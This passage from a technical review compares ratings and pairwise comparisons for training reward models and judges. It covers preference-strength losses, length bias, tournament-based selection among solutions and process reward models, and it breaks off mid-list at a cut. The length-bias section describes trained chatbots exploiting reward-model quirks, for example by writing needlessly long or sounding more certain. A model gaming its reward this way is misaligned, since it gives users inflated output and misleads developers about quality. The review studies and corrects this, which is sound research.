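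Equal numbers of ratings and comparisons don't cost the same either. White and colleagues gave each format equal time, but two-second clips are a poor guide to how long it takes to judge text. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes good ratings of answers as scarcer than comparisons, because detailed scores take more labour and need precise instructions. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, annotators took 10 seconds to 5 minutes to compare two answers, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents. A developer choosing a format for chatbot answers would need to know how good a reward model each format produces for the same money.

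### The same answers, rated and compared

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a matched test of ratings and comparisons on chatbot answers. Annotators first rated two answers to the same prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Three to five people judged most pairs.

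The two kinds of judgment agreed closely. The strength and direction of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5 percent of the time, a difference the ratings don't capture.

For each comparison, the team averaged the three most similar verdicts. They dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even these three were far apart, and another 22 percent where the average rounded to zero. This filtering raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement on the helpfulness ratings was 0.79, but the higher figure for comparisons doesn't show that they are more reliable, since the team had removed the pairs that annotators disagreed about.

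Both formats used the same prompts, answers and annotators, and all the reward models were trained from Llama 3.1 70B, so differences in these couldn't be mistaken for an effect of format. The amount of data did differ, since the ratings covered about 10,000 pairs of answers and only 6,766 pairs remained for training on comparisons. Annotators also saw both answers when they rated them, so a lenient annotator's extra point went to both, and the ratings already benefited from seeing the answers together. The annotators then compared the answers just after rating them, and probably tried to be consistent. The experiment therefore can't show how reward models trained on comparisons differ from those trained on ratings of answers that different people saw separately.

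### Putting preference strength into the loss

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the strength of preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Meta's margin loss subtracts m from the gap between the rewards of the chosen answer, $r_c$, and the rejected one, $r_r$:

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m).$$

Their own scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m:

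$$-m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

Suppose annotators rated one answer much better than another, and the reward model scores it higher by 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin loss is high even though the model ranks the answers correctly, because the gap is below the margin of 3. If the model instead scores the better answer lower by 3, the ordinary loss is 3.05, the margin loss 6.00 and the scaled loss 9.15, so the scaled loss concentrates training on serious mistakes.

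Multiplying by 3 has the same effect as including the comparison three times. This weighting determines which comparisons matter most when the reward model can't get them all right, without specifying how far apart the two rewards should be. Wang and colleagues add that annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, so giving those pairs less weight should also reduce the effect of errors.

RewardBench uses 2,985 pairs of answers to test whether a reward model gives the better answer the higher reward. On this test, the model trained on helpfulness ratings with squared error scored 93.0, and the model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4. The table shows the scores for training on comparisons, both alone and after training on helpfulness ratings.

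| Loss for comparisons | Comparisons alone | Ratings, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The scores support this, since the best model trained on comparisons alone was 0.3 points behind the best one trained on ratings alone, and chance alone can move a score by about half a point on a test of this size. For each model, the researchers also reported whichever version saved during training had the highest RewardBench score, which makes small differences even less reliable.

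Filtering the data made more difference than changing the format. When the team put back the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, their model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotator's verdict.

Combining the formats seems to have helped a little. The gain probably came from information in the comparisons rather than from extra training alone, since a second stage on pairs made from the original ratings gave only 92.9. Moving the combined model's parameters further in the direction the second stage had changed them raised its score to 94.1, which put it first among more than 140 reward models in October 2024.

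Reversing the order, with comparisons first, gave only 92.2. Rewards learned from comparisons have no fixed range. Wang and colleagues found values from about −35 to 5, so the second stage, which trained the model to predict ratings from 0 to 4, began with huge errors. In their best model, an answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the chosen answer in its pair as the rejected one. They recommend the rating-trained model for selecting data that meets a minimum standard, because a 3 on its scale means "mostly helpful" for any prompt.

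*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns from several feedback formats at once instead of in stages. It assumes that all the feedback depends on one hidden reward. It models comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. A rating depends on which thresholds the reward falls between, and the thresholds needn't be evenly spaced, so the step from 3 to 4 can be larger than the step from 4 to 5. In simulated control tasks, rewards learned jointly from ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops were better than those learned from only one of these.

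Wang and colleagues also trained pairwise reward models that write out their verdicts, but these did worse, scoring 90.0 or lower. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *GRAM-R²* when they trained both kinds on the same comparisons. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise version scored 79.2 percent on the RM-Bench benchmark and the pointwise version scored 76.0. The amount of data may explain the conflicting results, since the 2024 team had fewer than 7,000 pairs and the 2026 team had about a million.

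Preference strength can also come from labels on individual answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scaled loss that gives each pair a weight of 1, 3 or 10, depending on whether annotators labelled each answer good, normal or bad. A good answer paired with a bad one gets a weight of 10. Two good answers get the same weight as two bad ones, 1, so this loss still ignores the overall quality of the pair.

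*ResponseRank* (2025) learns preference strength from signals such as how long an annotator takes, since people tend to decide faster when one answer is clearly better. But some people are slower than others, so raw response times also have a scale bias. Whitfill and Slocum used their willingness-to-pay amounts in a small experiment where the two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could judge each model as a whole. Plain DPO picked the labeler's preferred model 83 percent of the time, and adding the amounts did significantly better.

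### From reward models to chatbots

A better RewardBench score doesn't guarantee a better chatbot. In Metz and colleagues' simulations, robots trained on learned rewards closer to the true one did not reliably perform better. One of Wang and colleagues' chatbot experiments isolates the effect of the feedback format fairly well. They trained Llama 3.1 70B by DPO, once on the direct comparisons and once on pairs made from the helpfulness ratings.

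| Test | Before training | Trained on comparisons | Trained on pairs made from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10) | 8.22 | 8.66 | 8.61 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (GPT-4 compares answers) | 38.1 | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Arena Hard (GPT-4 compares answers) | 55.7 | 52.8 | 47.7 |

Direct comparisons did much better on the two tests where the judge compares answers, but the two formats performed almost equally on MT-Bench, where the judge scores them. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their best-of-n experiment, where each reward model did best under its own format. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each with a follow-up, which may be too few to show a real difference. Heavy filtering may also have given the comparisons cleaner labels. Adding preference strength to DPO changed little, with AlpacaEval scores of 41.1 for the margin version and 41.0 for the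 scaled one.

Reinforcement learning with the best combined reward model produced a much stronger chatbot, which scored 57.6 on AlpacaEval and 85.0 on Arena Hard. Its MT-Bench answers were 27 percent longer than before training, up from 1,730 characters to about 2,200. The AlpacaEval score corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers, so Wang and colleagues believe the extra text was useful. Their annotators had instructions to penalise needless length and to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers.

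### Length bias after training

A reward model can learn a length bias even from careful judges if the better answers in the data tend to be longer. The bias is stronger when the judges also favour long answers.

The simplest way to measure this is to correlate rewards with length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, although the training data had no explicit preference for length. The paper attributes this to the Bradley–Terry loss, but the correlation alone doesn't show that, because a model trained on ratings of the same answers could learn the same shortcut. Some of the correlation may also be justified, since a longer answer can be more complete. A stricter test would be to lengthen an answer without improving it and check whether the reward rises, much as the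 distractor experiments did with judge models.

The paper's own correction reduced the correlation between length and reward to 0.47, the lowest of any method tested. Length accounted for 28 percent of the variance in rewards before the correction and 22 percent after it, so most of the association remained.

Reinforcement learning can turn a modest bias into a large one, because training keeps pushing the chatbot toward whatever earns more reward. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard algorithm doubled the average length of answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a version of Arena Hard. The paper's alternative rescales the rewards of a group of sampled answers to discourage needless length. It kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the score from 77.2 to 92.8, at least matching the standard algorithm's score, so almost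 all of the standard algorithm's extra tokens were unnecessary on this benchmark.

Developers can also correct the data or the reward model, and *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reviews several ways to do so. Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers removes length as a shortcut in the data. A length penalty subtracts reward as an answer gets longer, but this also penalizes proofs and contracts that need to be long. The ODIN method trains separate outputs for quality and length, then discards the length output before reinforcement learning. Combining several reward models makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one of them, but doesn't remove errors they share.

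*CoLD* (2025) describes a correction that compares each answer with others of similar length. Suppose a 300-word answer gets a reward of 4, and answers of about that length average 3.5. A 100-word answer gets a 2, and answers of about 100 words average 1. Subtracting the averages leaves the long answer with 0.5 and the short one with 1, so the short answer ranks higher. This resembles subtracting a lenient rater's average score, and it has the same weakness. It assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, so if long answers are better, the correction removes deserved reward too. Another method in the same list, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, separates the reward for length from the reward for quality and changes how it combines them from one prompt to the next. That could let length count for more in a request for a detailed report than in a yes-or-no question.

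*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias, even successfully, shifts optimization pressure to other biases. For example, a chatbot that can no longer earn reward by writing more may earn it by sounding more certain.

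## Choosing among complete solutions to a problem

Researchers can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against an answer key, and a program by running its tests, without relying on ratings or comparisons. They can therefore have one judge score a set of solutions and another compare them, then count how often each picks a correct one.

Choosing well among solutions matters because language models often solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* that GPT-6 Astra does 13 percentage points better on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, when it gets five attempts and any success counts. In ordinary use there is no answer key, so someone or something has to choose one of the five. The simplest method is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer.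 It needs no judge, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong, and it doesn't work for programs because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

### A search over whole solutions

*LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply preference learning to this problem. It used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B to write solutions to mathematics problems and a 2-billion-parameter reward model to compare them. It relied on search to improve the answers, without training Llama further.

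The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each point in the tree is a complete solution, and each branch leads to a rewritten version of it. One round, called a rollout, has four steps:

1. The search selects an existing solution to improve.
2. Llama writes a critique of that solution, then a new solution that takes the critique into account.
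3. The reward model compares the new solution with the others, and the system converts the results into a value between 0 and 1.
4. The search moves the older solution's value a tenth of the way toward the new one's, so that solutions with good rewrites become more attractive.

In the first step, the search has to balance solutions that look good against those it has hardly tried. It picks the branch with the highest

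$$Q + 1.4\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where Q is the branch's value, n is how often the search has taken that branch, and N is the number of visits to the solution it starts from. Suppose N is 10. A branch with a value of 0.9 that the search has taken eight times gets 1.65, and a branch with a value of 0.5 that it has taken twice gets 2.00. The search therefore tries the neglected branch next.

In one of the paper's examples, a rewrite corrects a wrong solution. Gerald used to run a race in 40 seconds, and a new diet makes him 10 percent faster. Llama's first solution added 4 seconds and got 44. The critique pointed out the mistake, and the rewritten solution subtracted the 4 seconds to get the expected answer of 36.

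The reward model takes a problem and two solutions and outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the first solution is better than the second. Zhang and colleagues trained it with DPO, using the correct output as the chosen answer and the incorrect output as the rejected one. Their 7,780,951 training examples came from two existing datasets. In one, people had marked the quality of each step in a solution, and the team assembled steps into complete solutions and preferred those with better steps. In the other, each solution had a label for whether its final answer was correct, and the team preferred the correct solutions.

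The method used pairs with a winner and a loser, as in preference learning, but chose the winner by judging correctness instead of asking people which solution they liked more. A labeler's fondness for long or confident answers therefore didn't decide the winner, though the reward model could still learn shortcuts from the data.

### Turning wins into scores

The search needs a score for each solution, but the reward model only compares two at a time. Zhang and colleagues convert these comparisons into scores with their Enhanced Borda Count, named after a voting method. Suppose there are four solutions, and the reward model prefers A to the other three, B to C and D, and C to D. In this table, 1 means the solution in the row beats the one in the column.

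| | A | B | C | D | Wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The method ranks solutions by their number of wins, then spaces the scores evenly:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of solutions} - 1}.$$

This score makes up 90 percent of a solution's value in the search. The other 10 percent comes from the share of its own rewrites that the solution beats.

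Before counting wins, the method applies transitive closure: if A beats B and B beats C, it records that A beats C. If the reward model had compared only A with B, B with C, and C with D, closure would have filled in the other three wins and produced the same table. Here, closure adds nothing because the reward model compared every pair consistently and there is no cycle.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Closure adds the reverse of each result in the cycle, so A, B and C have three wins each and D has none. To break the tie, the method uses the reward model's probabilities for each tied pair, but these form the same cycle. The final order then depends on which pairs the sorting program happens to check.

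The tie-break does help with a simpler inconsistency. Because of order effects, the reward model may output "Yes" whichever solution comes first. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 when A is first and 0.6 when B is first, both solutions count as winners, and the tie-break picks A because its probability is higher.

Closure can also make a single mistake more damaging. If the reward model gets one pair wrong among the original four solutions, preferring D to A, a plain count of wins gives 2 each to A and B and 1 each to C and D, so the better pair still leads. With closure, D also gets credit for beating everything A beats. But A, B and C still get credit for beating D, and therefore everything D beats, so all four solutions tie on three wins.

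The scores are relative, so the top solution gets a 1 even if every solution is wrong. If the search finds a fifth solution that beats the other four, A's score drops from 1 to 3/4 although A hasn't changed. The system can use these scores to decide which solution to work on next, but not to determine when it has found a correct answer or should give up. Similarly, training a reward model on comparisons doesn't set the overall level of its scores for each prompt.

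Zhang and colleagues prove that the scores converge to those of the true ranking as the number of repeated comparisons grows. The proof assumes that, for every pair, the reward model picks the better solution more than half the time. If it reliably picks a neat but wrong solution over an untidy correct one, repeating the comparison will reinforce the error rather than correct it.

### What LLaMA-Berry's results measure

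Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. All methods except the first used 16 rollouts.

| Method | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 76.6% | 2 of 30 |
| Repeated critique and rewriting, no tree | 78.2% | 2 of 30 |
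| Tree search, Llama evaluates its own solutions | 81.4% | 2 of 30 |
| Tree search with the pairwise reward model | 96.1% | 8 of 30 |

The reward model clearly improved the system, but the improvement may not have come from the comparison format. The third row uses an untrained model that evaluates its own work. The fourth row adds a second model, nearly 7.8 million training examples and the comparison format together. One could test the format by training a pointwise reward model on the same annotations and using it in the same search.

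It is also not entirely clear what the percentages count. The table reports the "solved rate", defined as the percentage of problems that have solutions meeting the grading criteria. Taken literally, this counts a problem as solved if any of its solutions is correct. The paper's main results use "rm@k", which counts a problem only if the reward model picks a correct solution from among k. So rm@k should be lower than the solved rate whenever the reward model picks a wrong solution when a correct one is available. But on GSM8K the solved rate is 95.0 percent with 8 rollouts and 96.1 percent with 16, while rm@k is 94.9 and 96.1 percent. On AIME the two measures are identical. Either the small reward model almost always picks a correct solution when there is one, or both names describe the same measurement.

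The result on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, makes the first explanation hard to believe. Llama alone scored 30.4 percent, and OpenAI's o1, a much stronger model, scored 78.0 percent. With 16 rollouts, LLaMA-Berry scored 92.4 percent, although Zhang and colleagues had trained its reward model only on mathematics. Each question has four options, so 16 independent random guesses would include the right one 99 percent of the time. A score of 92.4 percent would be extraordinary if the reward model had to choose one answer per question, but unremarkable if any correct answer among the 16 counted.

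Majority voting avoids this doubt, because a single correct solution among many wrong ones gets no credit. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare methods with Llama 3 8B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their search scored 39.6 percent with 16 rollouts. rStar, another tree search, scored 38.3 percent with 32 rollouts, and voting among 128 independent solutions scored 33.8 percent. The search therefore seems to produce better solutions, but by a much smaller margin than one would expect from the paper's rm@16 score of 63.8 percent.

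These results come from small models in 2024, and AIME 2024 is no longer a hard test. Buvanesh and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model released in 2025, does well on it in a single attempt.

### Knockout tournaments

Finding the best solution doesn't require a full ranking. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) describes a knockout tournament for choosing among a model's answers to ordinary instructions. The tournament compares answers in pairs, drops the loser of each pair, and outputs the last one left.

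Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to mathematics in *PairJudge RM*. They group solutions by final answer and match each one with a solution from another group, since two solutions with the same answer are both right or both wrong. PairJudge RM, a 7-billion-parameter model, reads both solutions, writes out its reasoning, and labels each as correct or incorrect. In one of their examples, a regular hexagon is made up of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches. One solution correctly gives the hexagon's perimeter as 42 inches. The other multiplies 21 by 6 to get 126, which wrongly includes the sides inside the hexagon, and is eliminated.

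PairJudge RM evaluates two solutions together and labels each one correct or incorrect, instead of choosing the better one. If it labels both correct, one advances at random, and if it labels both incorrect, neither advances. LLaMA-Berry's reward model can't reject both solutions in a pair.

The training data again relied on answer keys rather than subjective preferences. The team had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge tournaments among solutions to problems with known answers, which produced 2.2 million comparisons. They discarded comparisons that were badly formatted or in which Gemini mislabelled either solution, and kept 432,000.

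The next table shows how often each method picked a correct solution, averaged over three models that wrote solutions and over sets of 16, 32 and 64 solutions.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model trained on pairwise preferences | 62.4% | 27.8% |
| Best pointwise reward model on each test | 66.3% | 30.0% |
| Majority voting | 69.4% | 32.8% |
| PairJudge RM with knockout | 73.0% | 33.9% |

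Majority voting beat every existing reward model on average, so it is the most relevant baseline. PairJudge RM beat it by 3.6 points on MATH-500 and by 1.1 on the harder OlympiadBench. The existing pairwise model also reads two solutions at once, but it returns scores without writing out any reasoning. It had the lowest average of any method on MATH-500, so the pairwise format is not enough by itself. In a survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues conclude that models that write out their judgments typically select solutions better than those that only return a score. Some of PairJudge RM's advantage over the scoring models may therefore come from its written reasoning.

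The tournament may also help because it tolerates some errors. If 20 of 64 solutions share the correct answer, PairJudge RM can wrongly eliminate several of them and still select one of the others. A pointwise model that picks the highest-scoring solution fails if it overrates even one wrong solution badly enough.

A separate PairJudge experiment isolates the effect of the format better. It compared a pairwise judge with a pointwise one, called a critic, trained on the same problems and solutions with the same computing budget. Both wrote out their reasoning. The pairwise judge was more accurate, scoring 70.4 percent against the critic's 67.7 on MATH-500 and 64.2 against 56.9 on OlympiadBench. However, the two solutions in each test pair always had different answers, so the pairwise judge, unlike the critic, could infer that at least one was wrong. A real tournament provides the same clue,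 so the advantage is useful, but it doesn't show that comparing makes a judge better at checking each solution's reasoning.

A second matched experiment had more mixed results. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used the same judge models to choose among eight solutions in two ways. In one, the judge marked each step as correct or incorrect, and the solution with the highest share of correct steps won. In the other, the judge compared the solutions in a knockout tournament. The results are averages over seven tests.

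| Judge model | 7B solver: marking steps, knockout | 72B solver: marking steps, knockout |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 65.3%, 67.6% | 68.9%, 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 65.5%, 66.6% | 69.0%, 67.7% |

The knockout did better in three cases out of four. It beat majority voting by at most 1.4 points; majority voting scored 66.2 percent with the smaller solver and 70.2 percent with the larger one. The share of correct steps is also a crude score, because a ten-step solution with one fatal error gets 90 percent, more than a three-step solution with one error.

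### Models that judge their own solutions

In work from 2026, the model that wrote the solutions often judges them too, replacing the separate reward model. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) organises the judging as a tournament modelled on the Swiss system in chess, where nobody is eliminated and players meet opponents with similar records.

In each match, the model compares two solutions and scores each from 1 to 10. The solution with the higher score wins, and a 9–2 win counts for more than a 6–5 win. A solution's standing is its weighted share of wins. The first matches ensure that every solution meets a minimum number of opponents. Later matches pair solutions with similar standings, on the theory that close contests provide the most information.

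Singh and colleagues compared the tournament with scoring each solution alone on the same scale. With 16 solutions per problem, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, was 73.3 percent with the tournament and 66.1 percent with separate scores. They also tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from software projects, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing eight fixes for each. Choosing a fix by tournament solved 100 of the bugs, choosing by separate scores solved 85, and always taking the first fix solved 79.

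The researchers' own examples suggest that separate scoring can select a bad solution because the scores bunch together at the top. On one programming problem, the model gave 12 of the 16 solutions a perfect 10, and the selected solution was too slow to pass the tests. Scores also bunched at the top when judge models rated answers to questions about images. This explanation is simpler than the researchers' argument that separate scores lack a common scale. A single judge's leniency can't change the order of solutions to one problem.

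If bunched scores are the problem, scoring each solution several times and averaging should help, because a solution that gets 10, 10 and 8 would rank below one that gets three 10s. Singh and colleagues also compared the formats with equal numbers of model calls, but for pointwise scoring they used the extra calls to write more solutions rather than score the same ones again.

Buvanesh and colleagues compared pairwise judging with pointwise scores that were repeated and averaged. They matched the methods by dollar cost instead of number of calls, because a pairwise call contains more text. They also tested their own method, SCORPIO, which repeatedly divides the solutions into random groups of four and scores each group together. With 128 solutions per problem, SCORPIO's best accuracy on mathematics and puzzles was 2 to 7 points higher than the strongest alternative's. On programming problems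 from LiveCodeBench, all three methods were about equally accurate. The large advantage that Singh and colleagues found for comparing programs therefore seems to depend partly on how the budget for pointwise scoring is used.

The two teams also disagree about how to pair solutions for comparison. Singh and colleagues found that pairing closely matched solutions scored 76.3 percent on a set of 131 programming problems, compared with 72.5 percent for random pairing, a difference of five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues, who repeated their runs 20 times, found that close matches gave less consistent rankings than random ones, probably because they are harder to judge. Close matches did reduce consistent mistakes on programming problems.

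One mathematics problem shows how seeing other solutions can help a model score a solution. The task is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. The correct answer is 1/576, but 67 of the 128 solutions gave 576 because they assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1. Only 45 were correct, so majority voting failed. When GPT-OSS-20B scored one of the wrong solutions in isolation, it gave it a 10 in 19 of 20 trials. In random groups of four, the same solution got a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials. In one group, a rival answer of 1/576 led the model to consider whether the numbers could be less than 1, and it found the faulty assumption.

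Comparison helped because the second answer supplied evidence that the model had overlooked. The model's separate scores were wrong and very consistent, so averaging more of them or correcting for leniency would not have fixed them. Bohnet and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why employers relied less on stereotypes after seeing two candidates.

### The cost of comparing

Comparing every pair quickly becomes expensive. The table shows the number of judge calls each method needs for 8, 16 and 128 solutions.

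| Method | Calls for n solutions | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each solution once | n | 8 | 16 | 128 |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 7 | 15 | 127 |
| Score in groups of four, once | n/4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Swiss-style tournament, largest budget in *V1* | 3n | 24 | 48 | 384 |
| Compare every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 8,128 |

Judging each pair in both orders would double the pairwise figures. Pairwise calls are also longer, since the judge reads two solutions each time. A knockout takes more time to finish because each round has to wait for the one before. Sixteen solutions need four rounds, whereas a judge can score all sixteen in parallel.

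The best comparison method depends on how the results will be used. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares every pair and calculates chess-style Elo ratings when each solution needs a rating, but uses a knockout tournament when only the best one matters. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) is designed for training, where every solution needs a reward. It gives each solution up to three opponents instead of comparing every pair, which reduces the calls for eight solutions from 28 to at most 18.

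A knockout saves money by eliminating each solution after one loss. Suppose one of 16 solutions is correct, and the judge prefers it to any wrong one 90 percent of the time. The correct solution has to win four matches to finish first, and it does so only 66 percent of the time. If every pair is compared instead, it should win 13 or 14 of its 15 matches. The wrong solutions would average about seven wins if they beat one another equally often, so the correct one would usually finish first.

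### Cycles and consistent mistakes

Zhang and colleagues describe their reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes preferences transitive, meaning free of cycles. But the model computes each preference probability by reading both solutions together, so cycles remain possible. The team assumed that preferences between mathematical solutions are transitive and didn't measure how often the reward model violated this assumption.

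Any measured rate of cycles has to be compared with a baseline, because random noise also produces cycles. If three solutions are equally good and the judge picks at random, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts, or 25 percent, form a cycle. If the solutions have Bradley–Terry rewards of 3, 2 and 1, one verdict per pair still produces a cycle about 13 percent of the time. Only a rate above the one expected from noise would show that the judge's underlying preferences are circular.

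Many cycles in a judge's preferences are harmless when the aim is to find a correct solution. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves this for tournaments in which the judge compares every pair of solutions. Suppose three solutions are correct and five are wrong, and the judge is right whenever it compares a correct solution with a wrong one. Each correct solution then wins at least five comparisons, while each wrong one wins at most four, because it can beat only the other wrong ones. The solution with the most wins is therefore correct, even if the judge's preferences form cycles among the correct solutions or among the wrong ones. Under the same condition, a knockout also selects a correct solution, since a correct solution can lose only to another correct one.

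If a cycle includes both correct and wrong solutions, the judge must have preferred a wrong solution to a correct one at least once. But a judge can make that mistake without producing any cycles. For example, a judge that always prefers the more confident solution may have transitive preferences and still often choose wrong solutions.

Buvanesh and colleagues measured these mistakes directly. For each pair of a correct and a wrong solution, they estimated the probability p that the wrong one gets at least as high a score, then split it into two parts:

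$$p = p^2 + p(1-p).$$

They call the first part squared bias and the second part variance. If a judge gets a pair wrong half the time, each part is 0.25. If it gets the pair wrong every time, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0. "Bias" here covers any consistent mistake, including favoring confidently worded solutions and simply missing an error.

Doubling the number of SCORPIO judging rounds from 10 to 20 reduced variance by 19 to 28 percent but changed squared bias by at most 8 percent. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66 to 87 percent of the remaining error. SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below the share of problems with at least one correct candidate solution. There was also a gap of about 9 points with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

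Changing the judge helped more than adding rounds. When Qwen3.5-4B judged its own programs, it ranked the incorrect program at least as high as the correct one in 23 percent of pairs. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, this fell to 13 percent, and the share of problems where the selected program was correct rose from 57.0 to 71.6 percent. Gemma-4-E4B had about as much bias as Qwen but made different mistakes. The two disagreed on 13.9 percent of all pairs; Qwen was right on 6.2 percent and Gemma on 7.7 percent.

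## Comparing individual reasoning steps

A long solution often goes wrong at one step, and judging the solution as a whole doesn't show which. An outcome reward model assesses a solution by its final answer, while a process reward model scores each step. LLaMA-Berry's search rewrote whole solutions, but many other systems build a solution one step at a time, so they need a way to choose among possible next steps.

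The main difficulty is getting training labels for individual steps, because an answer key covers only the final answer. People can mark each step as right or wrong, as annotators did for PRM800K, a dataset with about 800,000 step labels. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so most developers estimate the value of a step automatically.

### Estimating the value of a step

The usual way to score a reasoning step is to have a language model complete the solution from that step several times and measure the share of final answers that are correct. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) calls this share the step's Monte Carlo reward, after the general name for estimates made by random sampling.

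Suppose a model finishes each of four partial solutions eight times. The last column gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with each count of successes (a 95 percent interval).

| Correct completions | Estimated value | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 53% to 98% |
| 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 31% to 86% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 22% to 78% |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 2% to 47% |

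Eight completions per step are too few to estimate any of these values precisely. The steps with 5 and 4 correct completions are hardly distinguishable. Even if their true success rates were exactly 5/8 and 4/8, the worse step would get more correct completions 22 percent of the time and tie another 17 percent. It would take about 124 completions of each step for the gap between them to be twice its standard error. But eight completions are enough to order two steps with true rates of 7/8 and 1/8, because the worse step would tie or beat the better one only about 3 times in 10,000.

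A reward model trained with squared error has to reproduce the difference between 0.625 and 0.5, even though that difference may be due to chance. A developer who turns the counts into pairs can keep the 7-against-1 pair and drop the 5-against-4 pair.

Noise is a fairly weak reason to prefer pairs, because the estimates are right on average, so random errors partly cancel over many thousands of steps, and dropping close pairs discards real information. A better reason is that a success rate mixes the quality of the step with the difficulty of the problem. On an easy problem, a good next step might lead to the right answer 95 percent of the time and a poor one 80 percent. On a hard problem, the figures might be 20 and 2 percent. Much of what a model learns from predicting these numbers is how to predict difficulty, which doesn't help it choose between two next steps. If both steps continue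 the same partial solution, comparing them cancels the difficulty, just as comparing two answers cancels a judge's leniency. Comparing also adds noise, so *Pointwise or Pairwise* treats the choice as a tradeoff between bias and variance.

Many process reward models learn from right-or-wrong labels instead of success rates. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that the standard loss for such labels handles each step separately, so it doesn't directly widen the gap between a correct step and an incorrect alternative. The paper's loss directly widens that gap by pairing correct and incorrect steps that share a context, using existing labels.

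Sampling more completions doesn't fix every error. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes wrong steps that get high values because the model later corrects the mistake, and correct steps that get low values because the model makes a mistake afterwards. Suppose a wrong step that is easy to repair leads to 6 correct completions out of 8, while a correct step that requires a hard calculation leads to 3. The wrong step would then be preferred in the pair, and more completions would only make this order look more certain.

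### Pairs of rival steps in rStar-Math

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to write steps and another to judge them. Each step combines a line of explanation with Python code, and the system discards steps whose code fails to run. A tree search tries up to eight candidates for each next step. When a path reaches a final answer, every step on it gains 1 point if the answer is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong. A step's Q-value is its total points divided by the number of paths through it, so it lies between −1 and 1. For example, a step on eight paths, five of them successful, has a Q-value of (5 − 3)/8, or 0.25.

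The search normally follows 16 paths per problem, so eight candidates for the first step get an average of two paths each. Guan and colleagues considered these Q-values too imprecise to use as scores, but good enough to separate clearly good steps from clearly bad ones. They used them to train what they call a process preference model:

1. Among the candidates that continue the same partial solution, they selected the two with the highest Q-values and the two with the lowest.
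2. They required the high-valued steps to lead to a correct final answer and the low-valued ones to an incorrect answer.
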